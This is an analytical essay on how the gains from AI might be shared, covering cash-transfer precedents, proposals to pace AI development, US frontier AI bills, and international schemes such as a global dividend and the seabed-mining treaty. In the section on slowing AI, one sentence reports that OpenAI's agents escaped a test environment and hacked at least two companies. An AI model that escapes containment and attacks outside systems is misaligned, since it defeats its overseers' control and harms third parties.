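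In March 2021 Congress enlarged the child tax credit for a year, from a maximum of $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also gave the full amount to parents who earned little or nothing, and the government paid half the credit in monthly instalments from July. The child poverty rate, counting taxes and benefits, fell from 9.7 percent in 2020 to 5.2 percent in 2021. The larger credit then lapsed, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent in 2022. The credit didn't cause the whole swing, because families also received emergency cheques in 2021 and none in 2022.

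If a government can pay nearly everyone within weeks, as these cases suggest, it doesn't have to start a full basic income years before people need it. But both programmes relied on borrowed money, so nobody had to give up shares or pay a new tax before the cheques went out. They are therefore weak evidence of how fast a government could take part of the AI industry from unwilling owners.

The child credit also shows that reforms passed in an emergency can lapse afterward. Parents of about 61 million children were receiving the monthly payments when they stopped. Supporters needed every Democratic vote in an evenly split Senate to renew them, so one senator's opposition blocked renewal. If Congress had made the larger credit permanent, opponents would have needed a majority to remove it.

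Social Security also came out of a crisis, and it has lasted for 90 years. Congress funded it with its own tax and set no expiry date. So crisis measures can last if legislators write them that way, though legislators often make them temporary to keep down the cost or win reluctant votes. A government could avoid some of this bargaining over votes and cost by drafting a permanent scheme before the crisis.

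### Slowing AI down

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, gives an economic argument for going slowly. In their model, a new technology raises output but might turn out to be harmful, and some industries can't return to their old methods if it does. Society learns more about the danger over time, so it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster if nothing goes wrong.

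Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country can adopt AI now or wait a year and learn whether it is dangerous. Adopting now adds 5 to output, but there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous and adopting now loses 100. The expected loss is 10, so waiting is better by 5. If AI could do twice as much good or harm, adopting now would gain 10 and lose 20 on average, so waiting would be better by 10. A more promising technology can therefore justify more caution. Companies will tend to adopt it too fast, because other people bear much of the harm.

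The harm in this model comes from misuse, and the model adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. The same reasoning could apply to distribution, since a population that lost its bargaining power might never get it back.

People in the AI industry have mostly asked for more time for the sake of safety. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, included senior executives. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the extra time to address new risks and work on security and oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

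Sam Altman came closer to the broader argument when he said AI might need pacing to give "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said this after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, so he was probably thinking more about security than taxes.

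Dario Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and control over the overall pace. All five are about safety, and none would make AI development wait for his separate ideas about taxes and basic income.

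The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already follows a 14-day version. A 90-day wait for each of four generations of models would add about a year. That might be enough time to set up a payment system, but Social Security didn't start paying monthly pensions until more than four years after it became law.

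Slower progress could help people win a share of the gains, because workers would keep some leverage for longer. But a delay doesn't force governments to pass tax laws. Governments could make AI progress depend on reform, for example by refusing to license stronger models until a system for paying every resident had been shown to work. This would give AI companies a reason to lobby for the payment system, though it would also let opponents of AI block progress by keeping the system unfinished.

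### What waiting would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a great many people could die if superintelligence is delayed. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people could live about 1,400 years on average. A 3 percent chance of that gives an expected 42 years, more than the 40 they have now, so on this simple calculation developing superintelligence would be worth a 97 percent risk of killing everyone.

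The calculation counts only people alive today, not the future generations that extinction would prevent. It also includes only two options, building superintelligence now or never. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, he finds that some delay is often worthwhile. Under many assumptions, he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

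The people who lose most from a delay are those who would die during it, mainly the old and the ill. Bostrom therefore favours an earlier date when he gives extra weight to the worst off.

But the 1,400-year figure is based on the assumption that people receive the treatments. Nearly five million children under five die every year, many from conditions that existing medicine could prevent or cure. Whether new cures save people like them depends partly on distribution.

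A rough calculation can compare the lives lost during a delay with the lives saved by better odds of sharing. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence could cure almost everything, with a 60 percent chance that everyone gets the cures and a 40 percent chance that hardly anyone does. Among people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it raised the chance that everyone gets the cures from 60 to 60.5 percent. So even a modest improvement in the odds could justify a short delay, but if politicians did nothing during that year, the delay would lose lives for no benefit.

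A country that slows down alone also risks losing influence over how the benefits are shared. If another country builds superintelligence first, laws about sharing American companies' profits may not matter much. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

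Lifland and colleagues are less convinced that speed protects a country's lead. They think that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the methods for training it, and perhaps the model itself. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they are right about theft, racing ahead might leave less time for reform without giving American voters any more control.

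### What is before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.
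- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

None of the three appears to contain a measure for sharing AI's gains, and Hashim and colleagues mention no tax, fund, payment or ownership rule in any of them. The sponsors' summary of the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety plans, incident reports, transparency, penalties and emergency powers. The draft would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. That might compensate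 a company whose computers an AI hacked, but it wouldn't help a clerk whose employer deliberately replaced her with AI.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, came slightly closer. It covered workforce development and AI literacy as well as safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bills that would share the gains, such as the Sanders fund bill, are separate from the main safety bills.

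Congress has been slow even on safety. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but the president favours light regulation and could veto any bill they pass, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

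The executive branch can move faster when it only has to tell companies what to do. A White House group on superintelligence gave leading AI developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It couldn't create a new tax or a permanent basic income that way, because both need an act of Congress.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, that would be September 2028, well after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers. The government would get its emergency power to stop dangerous models almost immediately, but a model could be safe by the bill's standards and still put millions of people out of work.

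## Sharing between countries

Even if Congress passed a law in time to share AI's gains, the money would probably go only to Americans. The Sanders fund would pay each American about $1,023 a year. If it paid everyone in the world instead, each person would get about $44 a year, and few American voters would choose that. Nearly all the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so people elsewhere, who make up almost four-fifths of the world's population, have no vote on what those companies owe.

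Investment in AI is even more concentrated than the companies are. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI in 2024, about 12 times as much as into Chinese AI and 24 times as much as into British AI, according to *The Agentic Economy* (2026). The American figure rose to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). These figures leave out most of the Chinese government's spending, but they give a fair idea of how far behind other countries are.

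### Cheap labour and imported machines

Poor countries that have caught up with rich ones have mostly done so by combining low-wage workers with machines and methods that rich countries had already invented. Suppose an operator with a sewing machine makes ten shirts an hour in any country. The operator costs $20 an hour in a rich country and $2 in a poor one, so a shirt costs $1.80 less to make in the poor country, which is more than enough to cover shipping. If a robot can do the operator's job for $1 an hour in either country, the poor country loses that advantage, and the factory might as well be near its customers.

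Korinek and Stiglitz describe exporting cheap manufactured goods as the one development strategy that has been enormously successful over the past fifty years. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to stick to growing rice. It built factories instead, and moved on to products that were harder to make as its workers learned. This strategy was already getting harder before modern AI. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) cites work by the economist Dani Rodrik showing that many countries have been losing industry in recent decades, partly because of labour-saving machines. Some countries still depend heavily on manufactured exports, including Bangladesh, where clothing makes up about four-fifths of exports.

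Korinek and Stiglitz show that a technology can make the world richer but a country poorer. In an illustration with invented numbers, the world produces 100 and pays 60 of it for labour. A poor country supplies a third of the labour and owns nothing else, so it gets 20. A new technology then raises world output to 120 but cuts the amount paid for labour to 48, so the poor country gets 16. The rest of the world could give it the 4 it lost and still be 20 better off than before, but no government can tax the winners in one country to compensate the losers in another.

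In one model, wages may recover as owners add more capital, but not if machines can fully replace workers. Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion about full automation. If labour no longer matters, a country's income depends on how much capital it has, so a country with thirty times as much capital per person as its neighbour will stay roughly thirty times as rich. Poor countries would also lose the wages that migrants send home, which came to about $685 billion in 2024, more than three times what rich countries gave in aid.

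*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes two possible paths for poor countries. In the more hopeful one, AI lets them skip slow industrial growth. In the other, rich countries bypass them because they need neither poor countries' workers nor their markets. Both could be partly right. A village that has never had a doctor could gain a great deal from a nearly free AI doctor, even if its country fell further behind, but its people would still need some income to buy medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

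### What a country can do without its own AI companies

A government can tax what foreign AI companies sell to its people, through an ordinary consumption tax or a tax on tokens. It could also claim part of their profits. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing a multinational's worldwide profits between countries by a formula, though they warn that a formula based only on sales may favour rich countries, which buy more.

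Countries with large markets have some leverage over AI companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes countries that host no leading developer but can still influence how companies deploy their models, because the companies want customers there. Even so, Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small, poor country would find it much harder to resist such pressure. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want developing countries to band together, as European countries do through the EU.

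A country can also buy shares in the companies whose AI might replace its workers. Suppose 10 million people each earn $2,000 a year, and their government saves 2 percent of national income for five years. It then has $2 billion, or $200 per person, which it invests in foreign shares. AI then halves everyone's wages and makes the shares ten times as valuable. If the fund pays out 5 percent a year, each person gets $100 a year, a tenth of the $1,000 a year they have lost. Replacing the whole loss would have taken an initial fund of $20 billion, a full year's national income. If AI stalled and the shares halved in value instead, the country would have lost $100 per person that it could have spent on clinics.

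So this insurance works best for rich countries, which need it least. Norway has no leading AI company, but its sovereign wealth fund held about $310,000 for each Norwegian at the end of 2024.

A state fund can invest in private deals that are closed to ordinary savers, though putting all its money into a few AI companies would be risky. *Sovereign by necessity* calls the leading AI companies commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings.

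The safety of foreign shares also depends on the government of the country where the company is based. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes on American companies it considered unfair. Congress removed the measure before the bill became law, but the measure shows how a country that taxed AI sales could put its shares in American AI companies at risk.

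Some countries have energy or minerals that AI companies need. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, according to Trammell and Patel. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Korinek and Stiglitz also worry that AI will help industry use fewer resources, which would reduce demand and hurt the countries that export them.

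*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares today's deals, in which countries open up their land and resources in return for AI infrastructure, with Aramco's role in Saudi Arabia. Aramco was an American-owned oil company that provided much of what the new state needed. When Saudi Arabia took it over in stages between 1973 and 1980, the oil was still in the ground. A government that took over a data centre, by contrast, would get processors that soon become obsolete, and the company could refuse to supply new ones. The government would do better to ask for shares or guaranteed computing power before granting the land.

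Minerals give more leverage when one country dominates the supply. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025, and the price more than doubled within the year. But the deep seabed also holds a lot of cobalt, which could limit that leverage.

### A dividend for the whole world

Korinek and Stiglitz say they would welcome a basic income that was literally "universal", covering every citizen of the world and not just people born in places that can afford one. Yelizarova proposes such an income in *The Missing Institution*. A global fund would hold part of the wealth AI creates and make regular payments to individuals, starting with the poorest communities and adding others as it grew. Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's gains, argues that people have a claim to this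 wealth because companies build AI from public data and accumulated human knowledge. She suggests that if AI companies want exemptions from copyright law, the public could ask for an income in exchange.

One of her models is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they grow up.

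Sharing with the poorest first would cost far less than sharing equally with everyone. Rich countries gave about $212 billion in aid in 2024, before the United States and others made deep cuts. Divided equally among the world's 8 billion people, that would be about $26 each. The Windfall Clause would raise roughly the same amount if one company made $2 trillion a year.

| Payment | Recipients | Yearly cost | Compared with aid in 2024 |
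|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a day | Poorest 800 million people | $292 billion | 1.4 times |
| $1 a day | Everyone | $2.9 trillion | 14 times |
| $1,000 a year | Everyone | $8 trillion | 38 times |
| $1,000 a month | Everyone | $96 trillion | 450 times |

About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and an extra dollar a day would transform many of their lives. Rich countries could afford that today. Giving people everywhere an income that could replace their wages would take most of what the world now produces, so it would have to wait until AI makes the economy much larger.

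Yelizarova acknowledges that raising the money would be hard. The fund could buy shares in AI companies, but like a national fund, it would have to buy early and guess which companies will profit. AI companies could make large customers pay into the fund when they automate jobs, but any company that refused to join would attract those customers. Governments could contribute some of their tax revenue if their voters agreed.

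She doesn't expect countries to create such a fund through foresight alone. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, for example, came out of a depression and a world war. In her view, the reason to work on a global dividend now is to have a draft ready when a crisis comes. This aim is more modest and more realistic than settling the rules first.

### The seabed

Governments once tried to agree on how to share a new kind of wealth before anyone had the technology to collect it. Potato-sized rocks containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, outside any country's territory. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared these resources "the common heritage of mankind". Part XI of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this principle into detailed rules.

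The Convention provided for an International Seabed Authority to control mining. To mine, a company from a rich country would have to identify enough seabed for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Miners would have to sell the Enterprise any of their technology that it couldn't buy elsewhere. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, and production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

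The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, partly because they objected to the forced sale of technology. These countries had most of the companies that could do the mining. By 1994 the Convention was about to take effect with hardly any rich members.

Governments then rewrote the rules so that rich countries would join. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) cancelled the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to pay for the Enterprise's mine. Developing countries would have to buy the technology on commercial terms. The Agreement also offered a seat on the Authority's governing council to the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. It kept the reserved areas. It also kept a promise to help countries that lost income from mining on land, but only with money the Authority had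 left over.

Most rich countries joined. The United States signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never approved it, so the country has not joined and still does not hold the seat. Developing countries had given up much of what they had won to get the United States to join.

America also passed its own law in 1980, which lets it license its companies to mine in international waters. The law originally included a small tax on seabed minerals, with the revenue to be shared under a future treaty. The tax expired after ten years, before anyone had mined anything.

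The law mattered little until April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts since 2001 but still had no rules for mining by March 2026, almost three years after its deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026). A request by the Pacific island of Nauru, which was sponsoring a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, had triggered that deadline. The firm has since applied to the United States instead.

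Companies have obtained or requested American rights to mine an area about half as large as the area already designated for mining internationally in the part of the Pacific that interests miners most, according to a Mongabay analysis published in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some of their claims overlap with areas the International Seabed Authority is holding for developing countries.

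Conservation groups sued in September 2026 over the government's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application, saying officials had kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

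The treaty has had some value. No company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, and most countries still accept that they need the Authority's permission. But mining has also been too difficult and expensive to be very tempting, so the rules were hardly tested before 2025. An early agreement can apparently last for decades while there is little to gain from breaking it. Once there is more to gain, a powerful country that never joined can ignore the agreement, and its companies can do so without breaking the law.

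AI would be harder to share than the seabed, which nobody owned in 1970.

### Bargaining with a known leader

Countries, like companies, agree to share more easily when none of them knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build AI that will be worth 100 to the winner, and they consider a deal in which the winner gives the loser 10. If their chances are equal, each expects to pay 5 and receive 5 on average, and the deal protects both from ending up with nothing. If one has an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects to pay 8 and receive 2, so it needs some other reason to sign.

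By late 2026 the leading countries are known, even if the winner isn't. The United States and China might still insure each other against losing, especially if stolen models could quickly close the gap, but they needn't include anyone else. Kenya, for example, never had a realistic chance of winning, so even ten years ago it had nothing to offer in such a deal.

Countries like Kenya might do better to wait, if growth is fast enough. Rich countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their income in aid in 1970, and about the same in 2024. If their economies grew 100-fold and they kept giving that share, aid would come to about $2,650 a year for everyone in the world, more than the average income in the poorest countries today. This would not require a treaty or greater generosity. But rich countries became far richer over that period without giving a larger share, and the recent cuts show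 how quickly they can reduce aid. Poor countries could also lose their export jobs years before rich economies had grown that much.

Korinek and Stiglitz think rich countries have a selfish reason to share, because poor countries might otherwise turn against open trade. That threat matters only while rich countries want to trade with them. The EU, India, Brazil and others could also jointly tax AI sales without American or Chinese consent. The tax would raise money as long as AI companies wanted customers in those countries, but owners whose machines supplied everything they needed could eventually stop selling abroad. Countries without AI companies therefore have good reason to adopt such a tax together soon, and to spend some of the proceeds on shares.
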